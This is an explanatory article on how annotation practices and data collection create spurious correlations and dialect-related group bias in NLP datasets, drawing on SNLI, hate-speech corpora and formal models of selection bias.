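# How annotation and data collection put spurious correlations and group bias into NLP training data

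## How labelled text is made, and two ways it can mislead

Labelled text is text in which every example carries a category, such as "hateful" or "harmless" for a tweet, or "contradiction" for a pair of sentences. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the computer processing of human language, use it to train and test models. The annotators who supply the categories may be paid workers on a crowdsourcing website, students, specialists, the researchers themselves or, increasingly, language models. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They point out that researchers often treat the resulting labels as ground truth, the correct answers against which they measure everything else.

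Those answers can mislead a model in two ways. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation, a link between a feature of the text and a label that holds in the dataset but does not reflect the task. It can also contain group bias, meaning systematic differences in how often annotators or models mislabel texts by or about different social groups, or in how often such texts enter the dataset. Both can come from ordinary decisions about how to collect data, without bad faith or carelessness.

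### From photo captions to a trained model

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) illustrates those decisions. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be either (neutral).

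For premises, the team took captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that crowdworkers had written for some 30,000 photographs in an earlier project. A caption and a hypothesis about the same scene leave much less doubt about whether the two sentences describe the same event. The team gives the example of two sentences about a sinking boat, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they concern the same event and are compatible if they do not, so two careful annotators could reasonably disagree. Using captions also limited the subject matter to everyday scenes, most of them outdoors and many with dogs.

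Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a photo's caption without the photo. They had to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, so each label was set before its sentence was written. The instructions included one worked example. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", it gave "There are animals outdoors" as true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possible and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as false. About 2,500 workers took part. Some reused one sentence for many different captions, and the team added a warning against this to its FAQ.

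An annotator asked to write a sentence for a given label may write one that doesn't fit it. For about 10% of the pairs, the SNLI team therefore asked four more annotators, mostly from a group of about 30 trusted workers, to choose a label. With the writer's own label that made five votes, and any label with at least three became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. This is the usual form of majority vote, and *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced the more varied NLI dataset MultiNLI, describes the same rule. In SNLI, all five votes agreed for 58% of the checked pairs. In 6.8%, the majority chose a different label from the writer's. About 2% had no majority, so the team left them out of its experiments. The unchecked pairs, which make up most of the training data, keep the label their writer was aiming for.

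Finally, the team divided the pairs into 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development (checking a model while building it) and 10,000 for testing. During training, a model predicts the label of each pair, and the training procedure adjusts it to make wrong predictions less likely. The test set measures how well the model does on pairs it has not seen. To keep the three sets separate, the team put each caption in only one of them. Their best neural network, an LSTM (a type that processes a sentence word by word), labelled 77.6% of the test pairs correctly, compared with about a third for random guessing.

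In many other datasets, annotators only label existing texts. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They sampled about 25,000 tweets containing these terms and gave each to three or more crowdworkers, with a definition of hate speech and a warning that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hateful. Majority vote sorted 24,802 tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, labelled 80,000 tweets with five judgments each. Because abusive tweets make up only 0.1% to 3% of all tweets, depending on the kind of abuse, they selected one in eight of their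 tweets for negative sentiment and offensive words and drew the rest at random.

### Why the usual test misses the flaws

The SNLI split separated the pairs only by caption, and the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses in all three sets, from the same instructions and worked example. If those workers often use "not" when they need a false sentence, "not" will go with contradiction as often in the test set as in the training set. A model that has learned only this pattern will still gain points on the test. The test score correctly measures how well the model predicts labels made this way, but readers tend to treat it as a measure of how well the model can do the task.

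Testing a model on data from another source can expose the difference. Bowman and colleagues also tested their SNLI-trained LSTM on SICK, an NLI dataset that other researchers had built by a partly automatic method. Its accuracy was 77.6% on SNLI but 46.7% on SICK, where the same kind of network reached 71.3% when trained on SICK. The SNLI-trained model labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, which the team suspected was due to small differences in how the two projects had posed the question to annotators. The SNLI test score did not predict the drop in accuracy, but the drop does not prove that the model relied on spurious correlations, since the SICK sentences differ in other respects too.

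### A clue in the hypothesis

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give a typical example from SNLI. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For the contradicting hypothesis, a worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The label is right, but someone who saw only the hypothesis could have guessed it from the word "not". A simple classifier that never saw the premises labelled about 67% of SNLI correctly. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts, meaning spurious correlations that come from the way researchers asked annotators to work. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which every example with the phrase "nobody is" was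 labelled contradiction.

A model that uses the clue has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on similar data and fails elsewhere. Ordinary training does little to discourage this. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) note in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that a model typically receives inputs and labels but no explanation of why a label fits. Training also aims for the lowest average error, as Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, and any feature that predicts the label will reduce that error. Detecting the word "not" is much easier than working out what a premise about bamboo sticks implies.

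### A harmless sentence marked as toxic

African American English (AAE) is a dialect of English that many African Americans use, though not in every setting. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared AAE phrases with their general American English equivalents on Perspective, a public tool that scores text for toxicity. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although the two sentences mean the same thing and AAE speakers understand the second as harmless. Perspective had learned from labels by crowdworkers who saw only the text, with no information about its author. An annotator who does not know the dialect can easily mistake such a sentence for an insult and label it offensive.

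The usual measure of this kind of error is the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that an annotator or a classifier wrongly marks as harmful. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, it classified 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. These rates treat the crowdworkers' labels as correct, so when the classifier flags a harmless AAE tweet that they had also mislabelled, it counts as a correct detection. The true false positive rate for AAE may therefore be higher. Sap and colleagues also compared how often a classifier flags each dialect overall. This comparison doesn't depend on the crowdworkers' labels for those tweets, but it assumes, as they state, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect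 than in another.

Newer systems still struggle to tell harmful language from harmless language that resembles it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on such look-alikes, such as a swear word used to attack women and the same word used to praise an idea. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. The experiment compares languages, not dialects, so it is only indirect evidence about AAE.

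Group bias and spurious correlation can overlap. If annotators mark AAE tweets as offensive too often, dialect predicts the label, and a classifier can use it as a shortcut, just as an NLI model uses the word "not". Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets. In every case, the classifiers tended to label AAE tweets as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

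The bamboo sticks pair is labelled correctly but belongs to a skewed mix of examples. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any single example incorrect, so more annotators checking the pair would find nothing to change. But the label "offensive" on a harmless AAE tweet is wrong, and someone who knows the dialect could correct it. A skewed mix can also link dialect to the label. A keyword search might bring in mainly those AAE tweets that contain slurs or insults, and then dialect would predict the label even if the annotators had judged every tweet correctly.

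### Random and systematic label error

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from text to text, from systematic error, which moves labels in a consistent direction. An annotator makes random errors by occasionally clicking the wrong button, and systematic errors by regularly reading AAE as rude. Language models can make systematic errors too. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that if a model misclassifies texts from one demographic group more often, its annotations carry a structured bias.

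Majority vote works well against random error. If five annotators choose between two labels and each independently gets 10% of texts wrong, the majority will be wrong on less than 1% of texts. Majority vote does not correct a shared misreading. If all five annotators take a harmless phrase for an insult, they will agree on the wrong label. Using a panel of language models does not reliably solve this problem. According to *JABER* (2026), models that share a family, training data or prompts tend to make similar errors, so their votes may provide far less evidence than the same number of independent votes.

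Random and systematic errors also affect a learning algorithm differently. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated a dataset whose true labels they knew, corrupted the labels and trained a neural network on them. They scored the network against both corrupted labels, which are all that researchers normally have, and the true ones. After random corruption, the network scored better against the true labels, because the errors contained no pattern for it to learn and the corrupted test set counted some of its correct predictions as mistakes. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and with enough overuse the score against the corrupted labels was higher than the score against the true ones. Where the features were only weakly related to the true labels, this could happen even with annotator agreement above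 0.8 on the kappa scale (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), a level that many in the field took as a guarantee of quality.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of systematic error that differs by group. Annotators label 1,000 texts from each of two groups, A and B, and 10% of each group's texts are toxic. The annotators catch all the toxic texts, but they also wrongly mark 20% of group A's harmless texts and 5% of group B's as toxic.

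| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic texts, all labelled toxic | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless texts labelled toxic | 180 | 45 |
| All texts labelled toxic | 280 (28%) | 145 (14.5%) |

The labels alone make group A appear to write almost twice as many toxic texts as group B. A classifier that learned to match these labels perfectly would have a measured accuracy of 100% and a measured false positive rate of zero for both groups. Its real false positive rates would be the same as the annotators', 20% for group A and 5% for group B. Of the group A texts it flagged, 64% would be harmless, compared with 31% for group B.

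A classifier can match the labels this closely only if the annotators' mistakes correlate with something visible in the text, such as dialect words. If the 180 mistakes were spread randomly across group A's harmless texts, a classifier that always picks the likelier label could still classify those texts correctly, because four in five of them have the right label. A system that gives scores, as Perspective does, would be more vulnerable to random mistakes. If the text reveals the group, a harmless text from group A would score about 0.20 and one from group B about 0.05, and any cut-off between the two would flag all of group A's harmless texts and none of group B's.

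Requiring a classifier to treat groups equally does not help if equality is measured with the same faulty labels. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, construct a case in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other group's are wrong. They require the classifier to have the same true positive rate (the share of positive cases it finds) in both groups. The rate is 50% in each group when measured with the recorded labels, but with the true labels it is 50% in the correctly labelled group and about 67% in the other.

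## When a correlation counts as spurious, and how biased collection creates one

A film review that contains the word "amazing" is more likely to be favourable, and a person sorting reviews by hand would pay attention to it. The link between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI looks more like an accident of how the dataset was built. Researchers have not agreed on a rule for calling one link genuine and the other spurious. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) noted that the field still lacked a single formal definition of a shortcut feature.

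Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or from a third variable that influences both. Machine learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found a causal definition in only 12 of the 287 papers they examined, about 4%. The others judged a correlation by whether it would hold on new data (44% of papers), whether it was relevant to the task (36%), whether it could do harm (28%) or whether a person would use it (18%), and some papers used several of these criteria. A correlation can be spurious under one definition but not another. For example, the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so the link between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough to help predict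 the tides.

In NLP, much of the argument concerns single words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found three definitions of a spurious correlation in use. The first is a link between a word and a label that has no apparent reason. This fits "cat" but is harder to apply to "not", because negating a sentence is a real way to contradict it. The second is a link that works on some examples but does not hold in general. This could include even the link between "amazing" and positive sentiment, which fails in "not amazing" and in sarcasm, and the definition doesn't specify how often a link must fail to count. The third counts every link between a single word and a label as spurious.

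### Every single-word link

The broadest definition of a spurious correlation comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no feature gives any information about the label by itself. Given any word, each label must therefore have a probability of 0.5 in a two-label task, or one third in a three-label task such as NLI. They argue that language understanding tasks are competency problems, so any departure from these values is spurious.

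Gardner and colleagues argue that the meaning of a text lies in how its words combine. A competent speaker of English knows that "amazing" can follow a negation or be ironic, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the word is more common in favourable reviews, and that a system built only to sort reviews accurately should use this correlation. They consider it spurious, and want to exclude it, when the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion.

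The definition depends on what counts as a single feature, a choice that Gardner and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. Schwartz and Stanovsky use four training texts to show the difficulty. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" means positive, it will misclassify "not very good".

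Gardner and colleagues also make an exception for some pairs of verb and preposition. Their task was to decide whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". Some pairs, such as "have" and "of", almost always go with the same answer, but the team does not count them as artifacts because English grammar nearly determines that answer. This judgement relied on knowledge of English, since the pairs would count as spurious on the probabilities alone.

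### Changing the word and keeping the rest

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does. On a causal definition, only the correlation between "pizza" and the label is spurious.

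*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a requirement for models. Let Z be an aspect of a text that should not affect the prediction, such as the kind of food in a restaurant review. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the predicted sentiment. Eisenstein applies the same idea to the label, which is invariant to a word if changing the word never changes the label.

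A dataset normally contains only one version of each text, so nobody can check this condition from the data alone. Checking it requires either producing the other version or making assumptions about how the text arose. Producing the other version can be hard. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while leaving everything else the same.

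Feder and colleagues name two conditions for a spurious correlation. Some factor must be informative about both the text and the label in the training data, and the relationship between that factor and the label must not be guaranteed to hold elsewhere. They imagine a classifier that learns to recognise a disease from patient records. One hospital sees more cases of the disease and also starts its records with a standard paragraph, so the paragraph predicts the disease in the training data but not at a new hospital. A correlation can vary from one dataset to another without being spurious in the causal sense. The word "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but they do not regard its correlation with sentiment as spurious, because the word directly affects the sentiment.

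For group bias, whether a correlation counts as spurious also depends on whether the label is the correct one or the one annotators recorded. A harmless tweet in African American English is still harmless when rewritten in general American English with the same meaning, so dialect has no effect on the correct label. But annotators who misread the dialect may label the original offensive and the rewritten version harmless. Dialect then affects the recorded label, and a causal test that used recorded labels would wrongly treat dialect as a legitimate clue.

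### Words that the label depends on but that do not settle it

The word "not" does not fit neatly on either side of the causal distinction. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The pair is a contradiction, and nobody could tell without seeing "not". A model that ignored the word would fail here, but a model that answered "contradiction" every time it saw the word would fail on other pairs. They describe the relationship between a feature and a label with two quantities:

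- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with both the feature and the label would lose the label if something else that fits the context replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither the feature nor the label would gain the label if someone added the feature.

How much a feature affects the label depends on the surrounding text. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis has her angrily remark "This will not work!", the contradiction comes from "angrily", and removing "not" changes little. Joshi and colleagues therefore average a feature's effect over contexts. They define its spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, so a feature has zero spuriousness only if it produces the label in every context. They concede that this definition may make every feature in language spurious, and suggest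 treating features with a high probability of sufficiency as genuine in practice.

Their more useful distinction is between two kinds of spurious feature. An irrelevant feature, such as a director's name in a film review, has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. A feature like "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, so a model should use it together with the rest of the text. The table applies the three approaches to the four words.

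| Word and label | Gardner and colleagues | Causal test | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza", positive | Spurious | Spurious | Irrelevant |
| "amazing", positive | Spurious | Not spurious | Fairly sufficient, so only slightly spurious |
| "not", contradiction | Spurious | Changing it often changes the label | Necessary but not sufficient |
| "cat", contradiction | Spurious | Depends on the premise | Necessary in some pairs, never sufficient alone |

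Gururangan and colleagues think "cat" is common in SNLI's contradictions because so many of the photographs show dogs. If the premise describes a dog running and the hypothesis is "A cat is running", changing "cat" to "dog" removes the contradiction, so the word matters as much as "not" does. But if the premise has a man cooking in his kitchen and the hypothesis has him feeding a cat on a beach, changing the animal makes no difference. An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, and almost any word in the hypothesis can affect it. How often "cat" appears with the contradiction label is an accident of this dataset, and someone who had not seen the premise could exploit it to guess the label.

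A word can also have both a genuine and an accidental link to the same label. Joshi and colleagues point out that negation can really produce a contradiction, and that crowdworkers' habit of negating the premise strengthens the association between negation and the contradiction label.

They tested whether the distinction mattered in training, using RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses in MultiNLI, 90% of them neutral. Their necessary feature was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. For each feature, they balanced the labels among examples with it and among examples without it, then trained the model on one group and tested it on the other. With "!!", performance was similar in both groups. With overlap it differed widely, and a model trained on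 high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap did not predict the label in its training data. They suggest that high- and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" takes vocabulary, while inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes knowledge of the world. The experiment compares only one artificial feature with one natural one, so it illustrates the distinction but gives limited evidence of how much it matters.

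### How discarding examples creates a link

Gardner and colleagues also offer a simple model of how a correlation between a word and a label gets into a dataset. A collector draws a review at random from a source in which "amazing" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. If the review contains "amazing" and is negative, the collector discards it with probability r and draws again. Otherwise, the collector keeps it. Discarding approximates the effect of habits, instructions or sources that make some combinations of word and label rarer than others. Gardner and colleagues do not claim that people actually collect data this way.

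Suppose the collector comes across 1,000 reviews with "amazing", 500 positive and 500 negative. All 500 positive reviews stay, along with 500 × (1 − r) of the negative ones. Among the reviews kept, the probability of a positive label given the word is therefore

p = 500 / (500 + 500(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

Gardner and colleagues derive the same formula by following the draws one at a time. Let f be the share of all reviews in the source that contain the word, and let J be the probability that the next review the collector keeps contains the word and is positive. The first draw is such a review with probability f/2. With probability fr/2, the collector discards the draw and starts again, and the chance of success is still J. So J = f/2 + (fr/2)J, which gives J = f/(2 − fr).

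Let K be the probability that the next review kept contains the word, whatever its label. K also includes negative reviews that contain the word and are kept, so K = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2)K, which gives K = f(2 − r)/(2 − fr). Dividing J by K gives 1/(2 − r) again. The frequency f cancels out, so a given r distorts the link between word and label exactly as much for a rare word as for a common one.

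If r is 0, p is 0.5 and the word gives no information about the label. If the collector discards 10% of the negative reviews containing "amazing", p is 1/1.9, or 0.526. If the collector discards half, p is 1/1.5, or 0.667. As r approaches 1, so does p, and the word appears almost only with the positive label, much as "nobody" appears almost only in SNLI's contradictions.

SNLI differs from this case in two ways, but the result is similar. First, it has three labels. If a collector discards a share r of the examples that pair a word with either of two labels, the probability of the third label given that word is 1/(3 − 2r). With r at 0.5, it rises from one third to one half. Second, SNLI's workers knew the label before they wrote, so a worker who rejected one idea would have replaced it with another for the same label. With two labels, replacement changes the formula to (1 − fr)/(2 − r − fr),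 where f is the share of examples that contain the word before any are rejected. For a word in 1% of examples and r at 0.5, the probability is 0.666, compared with 0.667 without replacement.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help. Let n be the number of examples in the dataset that contain the word. Each has the positive label with probability p, so the share of positive labels among them has an average of p and a variance of

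p(1 − p)/n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)²n).

Gardner and colleagues mistakenly print the square of p(1 − p) in this formula, but the error does not affect their conclusion. The variance shrinks as n grows, while p does not change. The table shows the range within two standard deviations of the average, where the observed share will fall about 95% of the time.

| Examples containing the word | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
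|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.426 to 0.626 | 0.572 to 0.761 |
| 1,000 | 0.495 to 0.558 | 0.637 to 0.696 |
| 10,000 | 0.516 to 0.536 | 0.657 to 0.676 |

A sample of 100 examples is too small to distinguish a discard rate of 0.1 from no bias, because the range includes 0.5. With 10,000 examples the bias is clear, and Gardner and colleagues base a statistical test for artifacts on this effect of sample size. A larger dataset also gives a model more evidence for the false pattern.

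More annotators can help if their habits differ. Suppose annotators also discard a share s of the positive reviews with "amazing". The probability of a positive label becomes (1 − s)/(2 − r − s), which returns to 0.5 when s equals r. Gardner and colleagues expect opposite habits to cancel out if the habits are unrelated. Habits that come from shared instructions, common social attitudes or the ordinary frequency of words will not cancel out, however many annotators take part.

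### Three sources of correlation in a toy grammar

Eisenstein objects that Gardner and colleagues put too much blame on annotators' biases. He constructs a small grammar that produces restaurant reviews from a food, a verb phrase and an adjective phrase, as in "the pizza / turned out to be / crispy and delicious". Only the verb phrase and the adjective phrase determine the sentiment.

The grammar first samples a food and a sentiment. The pairs (pizza, positive) and (sushi, negative) each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two pairs each have probability (1 − α)/4. It then samples a plain or negated verb, where the probability of a plain verb is β₊ in positive sentences and β₋ in negative ones.

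| Sentiment | Plain verb | Negated verb |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "was delicious" (β₊) | "wasn't disappointing" (1 − β₊) |
| Negative | "was disappointing" (β₋) | "wasn't delicious" (1 − β₋) |

Each part of the sentence can become correlated with the sentiment for a different reason:

- **The food** predicts the sentiment unless α is 0. If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive.
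- **The verb** predicts it unless β₊ equals β₋, meaning that positive and negative sentences use negation equally often. If β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.8, negation appears in 10% of positive sentences and 20% of negative ones, so two thirds of the negated sentences are negative.
- **The adjective** predicts it unless β₊ equals 1 − β₋. With the same numbers, positive adjectives appear in 90% of positive sentences and 20% of negative ones, so 82% of the sentences with a positive adjective are positive.

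All three correlations disappear only if α is 0 and both β₊ and β₋ are one half. People would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Eisenstein notes that a lack of this balance is not bias in any reasonable sense, and that a larger grammar would add further conditions. In almost any collection of real text, some words will predict the label even if the text was collected well.

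A word can also affect the label when the data is perfectly balanced. When both β₊ and β₋ are one half, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that predicting the label is necessary but not sufficient for a word to be spurious in the causal sense.

He also explains why a word can be informative without being harmful. A model that had learned to associate "pizza" with praise would make mistakes on another website if reviewers there disliked pizza. "Delicious" would mislead the model only if the word's meaning changed, and he argues that the frequencies of words and constructions vary between settings more than the basic facts of a language do.

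A model still cannot safely rely on "delicious" alone. With β₊ at 0.9 and β₋ at 0.8, a model that looked only at the adjective would classify 85% of the sentences correctly, but it would do no better than guessing if half of all sentences contained a negation. Gardner and colleagues are right that a meaningful word can support a shortcut. To avoid the shortcut, the model has to learn how negation changes the word's meaning, which it cannot do if it ignores the word.

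In Eisenstein's grammar, the causal test and the test of equal label probabilities each give the same result for the negated verb as for the adjective. Researchers have worried much more about "not" predicting contradiction than about "delicious" predicting praise, because NLI is supposed to require comparing two sentences. Eisenstein therefore holds that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge, such as knowing that actors' names should not affect the sentiment of a film review. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave it to the analyst to decide whether a model may use a film's genre to predict its rating. In an image example from Steinmann and colleagues, the background is a spurious clue for classifying birds by their features but the relevant evidence for classifying them by habitat.

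Later work has combined statistical and causal checks. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, first takes examples that contain a suspected clue but where the label it usually accompanies is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than when the clue is absent, the method then generates altered versions of texts to test the clue's effect directly.

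### What the discarding model leaves out

Gardner and colleagues' model starts from a source in which each word is equally common with both labels, which is seldom true of real text. Steinmann and colleagues separate correlations that already exist in the world from those that sampling creates. For example, "amazing" was more common in favourable reviews before anyone collected them. The formula can be extended to include correlations that exist before collection. If a share q of the texts with a feature has a given label at the start, and the collector discards a share r of the texts with that feature but a different label, the given label's share becomes q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − r)). Suppose 10% of tweets in African American English are toxic, and a keyword search finds all of those but misses half of the harmless ones. Then 18% of the African American English tweets in the dataset will be toxic,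 even if every label is correct.

Discarding is an example of selection, in which both the feature and the label affect whether a text enters the dataset. Selection can happen without anyone looking at the feature or the label. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will predict a high rating. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) describes more generally how two factors that are independent in the world can become correlated in a dataset if both influence which texts get in.

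Veitch and colleagues contrast selection with confounding, in which a common cause produces the correlation even when no text is missing. For example, book reviewers might be more cheerful than clothing reviewers and also more willing to mark other people's reviews as helpful. Positive reviews would then receive more helpful votes even in a dataset that included every review. The hospital records example from Feder and colleagues is another case of confounding.

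The model also leaves out writing and labelling. Annotators who write hypotheses compose new sentences rather than select existing ones. They may copy a pattern from the worked example or add "not" because it is quick, and the formula can describe the resulting proportions but not the reason for them. The model also assumes that every label is correct, so it does not cover correlations that arise when annotators misread a dialect. Collecting the missing harmless texts would correct a selection problem, but annotators who misread the dialect would mislabel many of the new texts too.

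The cause of a correlation also determines what to require of a model. Veitch and colleagues show this for tasks in which the text determines the label, as when an annotator reads a tweet and judges whether it is toxic. If confounding links a group to the label, a model that is counterfactually invariant to the group must flag the same share of texts from each group. If selection creates the link, and the part of the text that the group does not influence would otherwise be enough to predict the label, the model must instead flag the same share of harmless texts from each group, and likewise for toxic texts. A model usually cannot meet both requirements, and the correlation alone does not show which one applies.

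## Choosing which texts to collect

Selection is hard to avoid when the texts a researcher needs are rare. Only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so a researcher who wanted 1,000 abusive tweets from a random sample would have to label between 33,000 and a million tweets. If too small a share of the training examples are abusive, a classifier tends to label everything as harmless, as Razo and Kübler (2020) note in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*.

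Collectors therefore look where they expect to find abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, distinguish two ways of doing this. In boosted random sampling, the collector starts with a random sample and adds posts more likely to be abusive. For example, the creators of a large collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages added comments by users blocked for personal attacks. In biased sampling, the collector skips the random sample and searches for particular words, or takes posts from pages on subjects that attract abuse.

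Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier, FastText, on each of six datasets and tested it on held-out posts from the same dataset. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of posts given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of posts deserving the label that get it), and averaged it over the two classes, abusive and harmless. They also counted how many abusive posts were explicit, meaning they contained a word from a list of abusive words.

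| Dataset | Source | Posts | Abusive | Sampling | Explicit, among abusive posts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 312,737 | 9.6% | Boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | 59,357 | 14.1% | Boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Various | 1,525 | 31.9% | Boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Various | 3,438 | 14.3% | Biased | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | 16,165 | 35.3% | Biased | 44.4% | 80.5 |
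| Kumar | Facebook | 15,000 | 58.1% | Biased | 32.7% | 70.4 |

Abuse that relies on sarcasm or stereotypes instead of abusive words should be harder to detect, and the classifier's scores mostly fall as the share of explicit abuse falls. The exception is the Waseem dataset, which Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. It had become by far the most frequently used dataset in the field. The classifier scored 80.5 on it, even though fewer than half of its abusive tweets contain a listed word.

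### Words, subjects and writers

Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 terms that were likely to appear alongside abuse. The search returned many tweets about women in sport, especially about whether women should commentate on football. Many of these were sexist, and the search returned very few harmless tweets about football. "Commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset. In Founta and colleagues' tweets, the top ten were all swear words, insults or slurs.

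Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the team read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. At least 13 of every 14 flagged tweets were therefore harmless. In Gardner and colleagues' discarding model, r is close to 1 here. The dataset is missing almost all the harmless tweets containing "football", so the word predicts abuse in it.

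The team then removed 25 such subject words from the dataset, and the F1 score fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. The search terms had become clues to whether a tweet was abusive, with "WomenAgainstFeminism" more common in abusive tweets and "gamergate" in harmless ones. The other two datasets made by biased sampling had similar problems. In Warner, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media, and almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In Kumar, common Arabic names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse.

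Many of the tweets found by searching for offensive words are crude but don't attack anyone. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared the dataset of tweets containing Hatebase terms with two others and found that the more a dataset relied on keywords, the smaller the share of its offensive posts that were abusive. If the search terms are also common in one group's everyday speech, the search will collect many of that group's tweets. Davidson and colleagues, whose classifiers flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) more often than tweets in Standard American English, advise collectors to check for this. They also suspect that oversampling abuse leads classifiers to flag too many tweets.

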